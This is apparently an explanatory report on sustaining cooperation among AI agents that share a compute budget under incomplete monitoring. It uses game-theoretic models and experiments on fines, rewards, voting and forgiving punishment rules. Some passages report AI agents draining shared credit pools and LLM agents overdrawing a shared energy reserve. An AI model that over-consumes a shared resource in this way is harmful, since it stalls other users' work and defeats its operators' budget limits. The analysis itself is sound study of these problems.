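# Sustaining Cooperation Among AI Agents Under Incomplete Monitoring: Punishment and Voluntary Commitment

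## Shared resources, free riders and partial monitoring

When several software agents share one compute budget, each has a reason to use more of it than is good for the group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. An organisation has a team of AI agents, meaning programs in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and repeats. The team shares a fixed pool of API credits, which pay for calls to a software service and reset every day. Each agent helps its own task by calling the service freely and gains nothing by saving credits, so together the agents empty the pool well before the reset. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that used little.

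That case is invented, but milder ones happen. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) pass on an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up a whole course's budget of tokens, the units of text that providers bill for.

Logs often give only a partial record of who spent what. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 110 entries about overspending or missing spending controls from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, and classified 22 of them under cost observability. Some gaps originate with the model provider, whose final message reporting usage may never arrive if a client cancels a reply partway through. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported budget trouble, so the counts show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

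A group in this position has a problem of cooperation under partial monitoring. Mathew (2026), in *Cooperation*, defines cooperation as an action in which an individual bears a cost to benefit others. A free rider benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating. Monitoring is partial, or incomplete, when some actions go unseen or are misreported. Biologists and economists studied cooperation long before AI agents existed, mostly using very small games.

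### The public goods game and the donation game

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows by some multiplier, and all members then share it equally, whether or not they contributed. If all five agents in a group contribute 1 each and the multiplier is 3, the pot grows from 5 to 15 and each agent gets 3 back, a net gain of 2.

If one agent keeps its contribution, the pot comes to 12 and everyone gets 2.4. The four contributors net 1.4 each. The free rider nets 2.4, which is 0.4 more than if it had contributed, because it keeps 1 and loses only 0.6, its fifth of the 3 that its contribution would have become. Both amounts are the same whatever the other four do, so free riding always gains an agent 0.4.

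| Agents contributing | Net payoff of each contributor | Net payoff of each free rider | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Each switch to free riding earns the switcher 0.4 and lowers the group's total payoff by 2. *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons* (Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, the dilemma exists when the multiplier lies between 1 and the size of the group. If the multiplier is below 1, the pot shrinks and nobody should contribute. If it is above 5 in a group of five, each agent gets back more than it put in from its own contribution alone, so selfish agents contribute without any prompting.

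The donation game has only two players. A player who cooperates loses *c* and the other player gains *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. Let *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 4. Defecting leaves a player 1 better off whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way each get 0 instead of 3. The game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), a study of commitment, uses it to make its general conditions easier to read.

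### Resources that run down

In both of these games every round starts fresh, but in fisheries, aquifers and pastures, what one user takes today affects how much is available tomorrow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes common-pool resources as resources that many users share, that regenerate over time, and that are hard to exclude anyone from using.

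*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a shared-resource model simple enough to work through by hand. With five users, a restrained user takes a tenth of the current stock each round and an intensive user takes a fifth. The remaining stock, *S*, then grows by 2*S*(1 − *S*/*K*), up to a maximum of *K*. Suppose *K* is 20 and the stock starts full. Five restrained users take 2 each and leave 10, which grows back to 20, so they can continue indefinitely. If one user switches to intensive use, it takes 4, the group leaves 8, and the stock recovers only to 17.6. If that user continues and the others stay restrained, the stock falls towards 12.5. At that level the intensive user gets 2.5 a round, still more than its original 2, while each of the others gets 1.25.

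With one intensive user, this game resembles the public goods game with a delay. A second intensive user makes the stock shrink by at least a tenth every round until nothing is left. The public goods game has no such threshold, because each additional free rider does the same damage as the last.

A compute budget only partly fits the description. Agents drain a daily pool of credits during the day, but the reset refills it however badly they behaved, and the owner can exclude an outsider by withdrawing a key. Willis and colleagues' example is a closer match, because many assistants share one rate-limited API and heavy use slows it down for all of them.

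Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language models on a shared energy reserve that regenerates. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with a private battery and access to the reserve, and were instructed to keep their own service running. They could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its fastest rate of renewal, and all overdrew it when demand was higher, although a computed plan under the same rules could have sustained it. The main comparison varied how fast the reserve regrew but not what the agents could see of one another, so it does not show how much the missing information contributed to the damage.

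### Three ways in which monitoring fails

Sometimes nobody sees the act, as when a cancelled reply's usage never reaches the log. A late record can be nearly as bad as none. If several sub-agents check the same balance at once, each may find enough money in it and all of them may spend. Khan reproduced this with a counter that had no lock, and the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. With a proper lock, they exceeded it in none.

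Partial monitoring can record a cooperator as a cheat. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents under fixed permissions and budgets, reserves a maximum amount before each call to a model. The system charges the full amount if it is unclear afterwards what happened and no better measurement exists. This is a sensible way to protect a budget, but it means that an agent that used a tenth of its reservation can appear in the accounts as having used all of it.

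Sometimes agents know the total but not who caused it. In the games of Willis and colleagues, players learn how many others cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. The five agents of the public goods game would have the same problem if they saw only their own shares. From a share of 2.4 instead of the expected 3, each contributor could infer that exactly one agent held back, but not which of the other four it was. Better records would solve that case, but not what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions add up to the harm and no single step is decisive. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that share one API key, addresses a similar case, in which each agent retries on its own when the service starts refusing requests, and the retries together can make the overload worse.

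Two numbers mostly describe how accurate monitoring is. The detection probability *q* is the chance that an act of cheating is seen and traced to the agent that did it. The false-alarm rate *f* is the chance that a cooperating agent is reported for cheating. Many models assume perfect monitoring (*q* = 1 and *f* = 0) without comment. For example, in the model by Hintze and colleagues, every punisher fines every defector in its group and nobody else.

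Judging a monitor requires both *q* and *f*. Suppose one of the five agents free rides, and an outsider who knows only the total accuses one of the five at random. Then *q* and *f* are both 0.2, so the accusation carries no information. Even a monitor with *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 produces, with one free rider among five, an average of 0.8 correct reports and 0.2 false ones a round (four contributors at 0.05 each). One report in five therefore names the wrong agent, and if all five cooperate, every report is false.

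### How evolutionary models choose between strategies

Predicting how a population of agents will behave requires knowing how strategies spread as well as what they earn. Evolutionary game theory assumes that strategies that earn more become more common. In biology this happens because individuals with successful strategies leave more offspring, and in social settings because people copy success. For AI agents, the copying could well happen among their users. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users who each run an assistant, compare results with another user chosen at random, and tend to switch to the model and instructions that earned more.

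The standard equation for a very large population is the replicator dynamics. If a share *x* of the population uses strategy A and the rest use B, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

where the two π terms are the average payoffs of A and B at that moment. A grows while it earns more than B. As *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains, the same equation follows if individuals copy better performers with a probability proportional to the gain they expect. In the donation game with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, a cooperator earns 4*x* − 1 on average and a defector earns 4*x*. The gap is −1 at every value of *x*. Cooperators therefore dwindle from any starting point, and the average payoff sinks from 3 towards 0 along with them. Any remedy has to change that gap.

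A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few agents who try something else do worse. In the donation game, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while the defectors earn 0, but cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 while the cooperators earn 3.

Two strategies can also both be stable. Suppose two agents can each reserve compute for a joint job or work solo. If both reserve, each gets a payoff of 5, but an agent that reserves when the other doesn't gets nothing. Working solo yields 3 regardless of what the other agent does. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Under the replicator dynamics, reserving spreads only if more than 60 percent of the population already does it, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

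Risk dominance is the usual way to compare strategies in such cases. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than its rival when opponents are equally likely to play either one. Here reserving averages 2.5 and working solo averages 3, so working solo is risk-dominant, even though agents would earn more if everyone reserved than if everyone worked solo.

The comparison matters because real populations are finite, and in a finite population luck can carry a strategy over a threshold like that 60 percent. Models of this kind usually let one agent compare itself with another and copy it with probability

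$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta}}$$

where Δ is how much more the other agent earns and β measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) analysed this rule. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. At β = 1, an agent copies a neighbour that earns 1 more about 73 percent of the time, so mistakes stay common.

A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it spreads from a single newcomer to the whole population. In a population of *N* agents whose payoffs make no difference, this probability is 1/*N*. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) gives the usual criterion that selection favours a strategy if its fixation probability is higher than 1/*N*. If A is more likely to take over a population of B than B is to take over a population of A, then A is risk-dominant. In large populations, this agrees with the half-and-half test. Han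 and colleagues also assume that agents only rarely try a strategy at random. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, and the fixation probabilities determine each strategy's share of that time. A claim that cooperation "wins" in such a model is about its share of time, and the population still spends some time defecting.

### Punishment and voluntary commitment

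Punishment is a loss that others impose on an agent after it has cheated. In peer punishment, one agent gives up *k* of its own payoff to impose a loss *F* on another. In pool punishment, group members contribute in advance to an institution that punishes free riders.

A voluntary commitment is an agreement to cooperate that agents make before they interact and that each may refuse. The proposer pays an arrangement cost ε, and an agent that accepts and then defects owes the other side compensation δ.

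Han and colleagues distinguish punishment from voluntary commitment by consent. An agent can punish a defector that never agreed to interact with it, but an agent can owe compensation only if it accepted a commitment. Both arrangements take resources to maintain, and an agent that cooperates but leaves others to provide those resources is a second-order free rider.

The two remedies also need different information. A punisher has to know who cheated. Before anything is at stake, a proposer learns whether the other side accepts, but it can collect δ only if it can later establish that the other side broke the agreement. The questions are how much cooperation each remedy can sustain when *q* is well below 1 and *f* is above 0, and whether these models' results also apply to AI agents that share a budget.

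## How the chance of detection sets the size of a punishment

In the five-agent public goods game, free riding gains an agent 0.4 a round. If the group catches a free rider with probability *q* and then takes *F* from it, free riding costs *qF* a round on average. It stops paying once

$$qF > 0.4$$

A group that catches every free rider needs a fine just above 0.4. If the chance of detection, *q*, is 0.25, the fine has to exceed 1.6, and at *q* = 0.1 it has to exceed 4. In any other game, that game's gain from cheating would replace the 0.4.

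This way of thinking about deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) traces the economic study of law enforcement to his work. Since only the product of *q* and *F* matters in the condition, a group could in principle save on monitoring by raising the fine, and nobody would pay a fine that deterred everyone. Two obstacles are that an agent can't lose more than it has and that monitors make mistakes.

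### What false alarms add

If the monitor reports a cooperator with probability *f*, cooperating costs *fF* a round on average. The fine now deters only through the difference between the two rates:

$$(q - f)F > 0.4$$

With *q* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05, *F* has to exceed 2 instead of 1.6. At that level, each cooperator loses 0.1 a round to undeserved fines, even if nobody in the group ever cheats.

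| Detection probability *q* | Smallest fine if *f* = 0 | Smallest fine if *f* = 0.05 | Average loss per cooperator if *f* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.06 | 6.67 | 40.00 | 2.00 |

In the bottom row, mistaken fines cost each cooperator 2 a round, which is all it gains when all five agents contribute. The fine still deters defection, but the agents would do just as well if none of them contributed. If an outsider accuses one of the five at random, a defector is as likely to be fined as a cooperator (*q* = *f*), and no fine, however large, deters defection.

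The loss per cooperator at the smallest sufficient fine is 0.4/(*q*/*f* − 1), so it depends only on the ratio of *q* to *f*. Suppose the group audits half the rounds, picked at random, instead of every round. Both *q* and *f* halve, the smallest sufficient fine doubles, and cooperators lose the same amount on average. Auditing less often is therefore fairly harmless, although each mistaken fine is twice as large and could ruin an agent with a small balance. Switching to a cheaper monitor that confuses cheats and cooperators more often raises the average loss, because the ratio falls and no increase in *F* makes up for it.

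All of this assumes agents that respond to average payoffs, and how people respond to noisy evidence is a question for experiments.

### Who pays to detect and punish

Someone also has to impose the fines. Under peer punishment, an agent pays *k* to take *F* from a free rider. If the free rider then starts to contribute, every member of the group receives an extra 0.6 a round, but only the punisher has paid *k*. The contributors who did not punish are second-order free riders. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having an outside institution hand out all rewards and punishments.

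When agents must do the punishing themselves, contributors who never punish earn more than those who do, and so replace them. Once punishers are rare, free riding becomes profitable again. When everyone cooperates, punishers earn as much as other contributors only if they can monitor without using resources. Otherwise they earn less even though there is nobody to punish.

Under pool punishment, members fund punishment in advance, so they know how much they will give up, but an agent can still decline to fund it. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) simulates populations of 50 in which groups of five play such a game. Each player first decides whether to give 0.7 to a punishment institution, then whether to contribute 1 to a pot. Each contribution is tripled and shared among the *other* four members, so a defector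 gains 1 by keeping its contribution, rather than the 0.4 it would gain if all five shared the pot. The institution then takes 1.5 from each defector for every player who funded it. Players may also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1.

Unusually, players in this model can also fund an institution that fines contributors. A defector gains nothing directly from this antisocial punishment, but relative payoffs matter because agents copy whoever earns more. A defector that gives up 0.7 to reduce the payoff of each contributor in its group by 1.5 widens its lead over them.

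García and Traulsen first assumed that players couldn't see which institutions existed before choosing whether to contribute. Adding the antisocial option then lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points. Defection rose by about 4 points, and the share of players staying out rose from 44 to 46 percent. Antisocial institutions never became common, but they lowered cooperation by briefly displacing cooperators, after which ordinary defectors, who don't support any institution, took over.

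Peer punishment is open to the same abuse, and antisocial punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as false alarms. If a cooperator faces an added chance *a* of a spiteful fine of the same size, the condition for deterrence becomes (*q* − *f* − *a*)*F* > 0.4. Raising *F* helps only if *q* exceeds *f* + *a*, because a larger fine also lets defectors do more harm to cooperators. Prior commitment is one proposed remedy.

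García and Traulsen's remedy is to let players see the institutions before they choose. This allows a strategy that funds nothing, contributes if an institution against free riding exists, and defects otherwise. Players who use it, called opportunists, are second-order free riders, but they stabilise cooperation. A player who funds the institution always gets 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. If *x* is the share of opportunists, an opportunist gets 2 when at least one of the other four members is a funder and 0 when none is, which averages 2(1 − *x*⁴). The two strategies earn the same when *x*⁴ = 0.35, or *x* ≈ 0.77. At that point, 23 percent of players fund the institution, and 73 percent of groups have at least one funder. If funders became rarer, more opportunists would be in groups without an institution and they would earn less on average, so the share of funders would rise again.

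A newcomer that funds antisocial punishment earns at most 0.8 in this population, against 1.3 for everyone else, so it can't spread. The balance also holds if an institution needs two funders. The funding share rises to 43 percent, and cooperation stays at about 72 percent of games. García and Traulsen argue that peer punishment has no such balance, because it would need an honest signal before the game that a punisher is present. The result shows that a visible institution can survive members who won't pay for it. It doesn't show how accurate the institution would have to be, because in the model every institution that exists fines every defector.

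### When inspectors respond to the fine

The deterrence condition treats *q* as a fixed property of the monitor. That suits an automatic log, but not an inspector who loses something by checking and so checks less when there is little to find. The inspection game models this second case. Ishikawa and Fontanari analyse a version with two populations, citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may inspect them. Under one set of payoffs, a citizen gains 4 from a crime, and a criminal who is inspected loses 10. An inspector loses 1 by inspecting and gains 4 if the inspection uncovers a crime.

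No pair of fixed choices is stable. If inspectors always inspect, citizens stop committing crimes. Inspectors then stop inspecting, and citizens gain from crime again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random at rates that leave the other side indifferent. Inspectors are indifferent when a quarter of citizens commit crimes, because the expected reward from an inspection is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, which equals its cost. Citizens are indifferent when inspectors check 40 percent of the time, because the expected penalty is then 0.4 × 10 = 4, which equals the gain from crime.

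Now double the penalty to 20. Citizens become indifferent at an inspection rate of 20 percent, so inspection halves. The crime rate stays at a quarter, because it depends only on what inspection costs and pays:

$$\text{crime rate} = \frac{\text{cost of inspecting}}{\text{reward for a catch}}, \qquad \text{inspection rate} = \frac{\text{gain from crime}}{\text{penalty}}$$

In this equilibrium, *qF* always equals the gain from cheating. George Tsebelis, who made the game famous, used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the chance of being caught as a fact of nature when another player decides it. A group that relies on this kind of monitor can reduce cheating by making inspection easier or by increasing the monitor's reward for catching a cheater.

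Heavier penalties don't reduce average crime under replicator dynamics either. Crime and inspection rates cycle endlessly, and their averages over the cycle equal the equilibrium rates. Very heavy penalties even raise the peaks in crime, because inspection falls so low that crime can approach 100 percent before inspectors react.

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that this changes in finite populations, where luck eventually ends the cycle and leaves every citizen behaving the same way. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy peers with higher payoffs, starting with half of the citizens committing crimes and half of the inspectors inspecting. Crime almost always died out if the penalty was either very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and was least likely to die out if the penalty was in between.

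The light-penalty result arises because nearly all inspectors have to inspect before a light penalty deters crime, so the cycle passes close to the point where all of them do. If chance eliminates the last inspector who doesn't inspect, the others have no one to copy that behavior from, and crime disappears. That could take a very long time. It also depends on nobody ever trying a strategy at random, because a single inspector who stopped inspecting in a crime-free population would earn more than the rest.

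The heavy-penalty result seems weaker as a guide to policy. In the simulations, the chance that an agent copies a peer equals the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest payoff difference possible in the game, and this divisor is the same for citizens and inspectors. When the penalty is huge, a criminal who has just been punished almost always switches after seeing a law-abiding peer, while inspectors rarely change their behavior because their payoff differences are tiny by comparison. Ishikawa and Fontanari say that the effect depends on this slowdown, but there is no obvious reason why a larger penalty for citizens should make inspectors slower to start shirking. If inspectors learned at their own pace, the old paradox might well return.

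With very few inspectors per citizen, the size of the penalty does not affect the outcome, which depends instead on the initial crime rate. If that rate is above the equilibrium of a quarter, all the inspectors quickly start inspecting and crime dies out. If it is below, they all stop inspecting and crime spreads through the population. A group that begins with few cheaters therefore loses its monitoring, at least where monitors are rewarded for catching someone.

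### When the resource can run out

Fines can make everyone obey the rules and still fail to save the resource. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a population of users together with the stock they draw on. A central inspector catches each violator with a fixed probability, so the model has no lazy inspectors or second-order free riders.

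Let *S* be the stock, *K* its maximum and *r* its growth rate. Each of *N* users has an allowance of *m* when the stock is full, and the allowance shrinks in proportion as the stock falls. Violators take more than that by a fraction α. If *x* is the share of users who keep to their allowance, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left(qF - \alpha m\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right) - Nm\frac{S}{K}\bigl[1+(1-x)\alpha\bigr]$$

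The first equation is the replicator dynamics with the deterrence condition built in, so compliance spreads while *qF* exceeds the gain from violating. That gain now varies with the stock. It is largest when the stock is full and shrinks towards zero as the stock runs down. The second equation gives the stock's rate of change as regrowth minus what everyone takes.

Chen and Szolnoki mostly use 1,000 users, a capacity of 1,000, an allowance of 0.5, a fine of 0.5, and violators who take 50% more than the allowance. Solving the equations with these values gives the following long-run outcomes.

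| Growth rate *r* | Detection probability *q* | Users who comply | Stock, as a share of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0% | 25% |

At a growth rate of 0.3, everyone ends up complying and the resource still disappears. When the stock is low, it regrows by about 30 percent per unit of time, while users who obey the rule take 50 percent. The rule lets users take too much, and better enforcement can't fix that. In general, the resource can't survive if the growth rate *r* is below *Nm*/*K*, which is 0.5 here.

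Punishment decides the resource's fate only in the middle range, where *r* lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The stock could then support a population of compliant users but not one of violators. Everyone complies if

$$qF > \alpha m\left(1-\frac{Nm}{rK}\right)$$

where the right-hand side is the gain from violating at the stock level that full compliance would leave. For *r* = 0.6 this comes to about 0.042, so a fine of 0.5 needs a detection probability of only one in twelve. Below that, compliant users and violators coexist, and the stock falls in proportion to *qF*. As *qF* gets close to zero, the share of compliant users approaches 60 percent, but the stock approaches nothing.

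When *r* is above 0.75, the resource survives even if everybody violates the rule, and punishment only affects how much of it is left. But full compliance is harder to enforce in this range, because a fuller stock makes violation more profitable. At *r* = 1, the detection probability has to exceed one in four, which is three times the threshold at *r* = 0.6.

Chen and Szolnoki also ran simulations with individual users, with the same overall result. Their work doesn't include false alarms. Adding them would replace *qF* with (*q* − *f*)*F* in the first equation, so at *r* = 1 and *f* = 0.05 the inspector would have to catch more than 30 percent of violators instead of 25 percent.

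### When to punish, and how hard

A group might enforce its rules all the time or only when the resource is scarce. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares fines that apply when the resource is abundant with fines that apply when it is scarce. Pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs depend on the state of the resource. Cooperators help the resource recover and defectors deplete it. Whenever a fine applies, every defector pays it, so detection is certain.

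If fines apply when the resource is abundant and exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator, full cooperation with a full resource becomes a stable state. Collapse remains stable too, because the fine shrinks to nothing as the resource runs out. The state a population reaches depends on where it starts. In one example, a population that started with 90 percent cooperators and a resource at 70 percent of its maximum reached full cooperation, while one that started with 35 percent cooperators and a resource at 30 percent collapsed. Most starting points led to collapse.

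If fines apply only when the resource is scarce, full cooperation with a full resource is never stable, because the fine disappears as the resource recovers and players again gain more by defecting. Fines that are too low let the resource collapse, and slightly higher ones can keep some players cooperating after the resource is gone. With other payoffs, fines within a certain range work, but raising them above a limit makes things worse. In one example, the resource settles at an intermediate level with fines between about 1.3 and 3.5, but swings ever more widely between plenty and depletion with a fine of 4.

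Cao and colleagues conclude that penalties should come early. That is reasonable advice for a regulator who has to choose between early and late penalties, but they say the stable outcomes under scarcity often leave resource levels low, and in their own formula the level rises with the fine. With the payoffs of one example, a fine of 1.5 leaves the resource about 10 percent full, and a fine of 5, equal to the biggest payoff in the game, leaves it about 70 percent full. They also don't compare either policy with a permanent fine. With the same payoffs, a permanent fine above 1.5 would make cooperation the better choice in every state of the resource, so regulators would not need to decide when to penalize.

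Mandal and colleagues study the strength of punishment and find a limit to what it can do alone. In their model, pairs of players repeat a donation game many times and respond to each other's last move, while the benefit *b* depends on the state of a renewable resource. An institution rewards players who cooperate with a defector and punishes those who defect against a cooperator. To prevent complete collapse from every possible starting strategy, the reward in the depleted state has to be larger than *c*, the cost of cooperating, however severe the punishment is.

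That result follows from whom the institution punishes. A player who defects against another defector is not fined, so even a large fine has no effect in a population of defectors. A lone cooperator among them loses *c* each time, and only a reward can offset that loss. If the institution also fined mutual defectors, as Cao and colleagues' does, a fine above *c* would make cooperation the better choice. The result is therefore better read as a warning about fines that apply only to players who defect against a cooperator.

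Incentives of similar strength can also keep the system from settling. Mandal and colleagues set the cost at 1 and, in the depleted state, the benefit at 2 and the punishment at 1.6. Rewards above 1.6 then led to a steady state, but a reward of 1.5 made behaviour and the resource oscillate endlessly. They also recommend moderate sanctions because harsh ones may drive partners away, but this is conjecture, since players in their model can't leave the game.

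## Punishment and reputation when the evidence is incomplete or wrong

People punish one another even when they know the records may be wrong. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how this affects cooperation and earnings. They put 339 students into groups of three that stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, every student either kept or contributed 20 points, and each contribution gave all three members 10 points each. A student therefore earned 10 more points by keeping the 20 than by contributing them, but each student earned 30 if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

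Some groups saw what everyone had done. Others saw a public record that listed a contributor as a free rider 10 percent of the time, but never the reverse, so *q* was 1 and *f* was 0.1. The students knew this. In some groups, they could then spend up to 5 points punishing each other member. Each point spent took 3 points from the target under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment.

| Records | Punishment | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings after punishment |
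| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | None | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| Noisy | None | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Noisy | Regular | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Noisy | Strong | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With noisy records, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left students with less than the 20 points they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment raised contributions much further, but the damage it did offset most of the gain. The loss under regular punishment is less certain than the averages suggest. Ambrus and Greiner find it in a regression, but a direct comparison of the 20 groups with regular punishment and the 19 without punishment shows no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.32).

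One reason for the poor earnings is that the punishing never stopped. Even if all three members contribute, at least one of them gets a false record in 27 percent of rounds. Under regular punishment, each point spent on a free rider also raised their chance of contributing in the next round by about 4 percentage points, while each point spent on a contributor lowered theirs by about 10. For contributors whose record was wrong, the drop was only about 2 percentage points, presumably because they could attribute the punishment to the error.

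The fines were also smaller than the gain from free riding. With noisy records and regular punishment, a student listed as a free rider lost about 6.7 points on average, and one listed as a contributor lost about 1.2. Under strong punishment, they lost about 10 and 1.6. These averages may understate the threat, because groups that punished hard soon had few free riders left to punish. Still, the fines alone probably don't explain why so many students contributed. Students may also have contributed so that the others would keep contributing.

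### Voting and rewards

Some students punished members whose record showed a contribution, but voting on punishment can prevent most of this. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, compared three ways to decide on punishment in groups of five that played 20 rounds. Under individual punishment, a member paid 5 points to take 15 from another. Under voting, a member lost 60 points if at least three of the other four voted for it, and the other four each paid 5. Under "dictator" punishment, one of those four, chosen at random, decided for the other three. Each student earned 50 points a round if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did. The noisy records had the same error rate as before.

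| Who decides | Earnings with accurate records | Earnings with noisy records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each member | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| A majority | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 49.6 | 45.9 |

Voting hardly changed how much free riders lost, but with noisy records, members listed as contributors lost an average of 0.2 points a round under voting, compared with 2.1 under individual punishment. The dictator's fines were as large as the majority's but did not help, so the improvement seems to come from requiring several people to agree.

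True contributors still lost 2.0 points a round under voting, down from 3.4, because some of them had false records and all the voters saw the same false record. Voting can stop spiteful punishment without correcting a mistake that all the voters share. If each voter had independently had a 10 percent chance of misreading a contribution, three or more of the four would have been wrong only about 0.4 percent of the time.

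The effectiveness of voting may also depend on stable groups. Ambrus and Greiner cite an earlier experiment, with accurate records and partners who changed after every round, in which voting produced less cooperation than individual punishment.

Rewards are another way to act on unreliable records. If everyone with a good record receives *W*, a contributor gets (1 − *f*)*W* on average and a free rider gets (1 − *q*)*W*. The difference is (*q* − *f*)*W*, so a reward gives the same incentive as a fine of the same size. But a mistaken fine leaves both the punisher and the target worse off, while a mistaken reward at least benefits someone. However, a fully cooperative group has to keep paying rewards, whereas with accurate records it would hardly ever have to fine anyone.

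Pan, Li and colleagues tested rewards in *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*, a public goods experiment in which either an authority or the players could reward contributors. Rewards from an authority generally led to the most cooperation, and rewards from peers gave the highest economic efficiency. Participants strongly preferred the authority. Shandong University's summary of the work, *Collaborative Paper by Zhu Chengkang, Niu Xiaofei and Li Jianbiao* (2025), lists three levels of accuracy in the records and claims that rewards have advantages over punishment when information is noisy. But the experiment compared the two reward systems with no rewards, not with punishment, so evidence for that claim has to come from other experiments.

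If the records show only a total, a group can't aim fines or rewards at individuals. Its members could stop cooperating, or it could punish them all. According to *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, punishing everyone induces cooperation when the members have helped to set up the punishment.

### Punishing by withdrawing cooperation

In a repeated game, players can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. Suppose two players repeat the donation game with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, and after each round there is a 98 percent chance of another, which makes 50 rounds on average. Both cooperate until one defects, and then neither cooperates again. A defector gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in every later round. If both players can see each other's moves, neither has a reason to defect, and each expects to earn 150 in total.

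Now suppose the players can't see each other's actions and have only a shared alarm, such as a warning that a common budget is lower than it should be. The alarm goes off 80 percent of the time if one player has defected, and 5 percent of the time if both have cooperated. Under the same unforgiving rule, a false alarm will end cooperation after about 20 rounds on average. Each player's expected total falls from 150 to 43.

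A forgiving rule does much better:

1. Both players cooperate until the alarm goes off.
2. They then both defect for one round and ignore the alarm in that round.
3. After that, they return to cooperation.

A player who defects during step 1 gains 1 but makes the alarm 75 percentage points more likely. Since an alarm reduces each player's total by about 3, the expected loss is a little over 2, which outweighs the gain. Each player now expects to earn 143 in total. If the alarm caught only 25 percent of defections, deterring them would take two rounds of punishment instead of one, and each player would still expect to earn 137.

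As with fines, deterrence depends on the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates, but the penalty here is lost cooperation. Players have to carry out the punishment even though they can both work out that the alarm was probably false, because if they ignored alarms, they could defect without being punished. Neither player wants to cooperate during the punishment round, because the other will defect.

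Withdrawing cooperation does more harm as groups grow. If five cooperators each have a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, at least one false alarm occurs in 23 percent of rounds, and everyone loses each time. People seem to adjust to noise. Ambrus and Greiner mention two experiments without direct punishment in which players forgave more when they couldn't observe actions accurately.

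The forgiving rule works because both players see the same alarm, so they know when to stop cooperating and when to start again. If each player has only a private signal, one may begin to punish while the other has no idea that anything is wrong. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a single mistake can disrupt cooperation, using tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and so on. With the payoffs above, the players take turns getting 4 and −1, so they average 1.5 instead of 3. A player who misread a cooperative act as a defection would start the same cycle.

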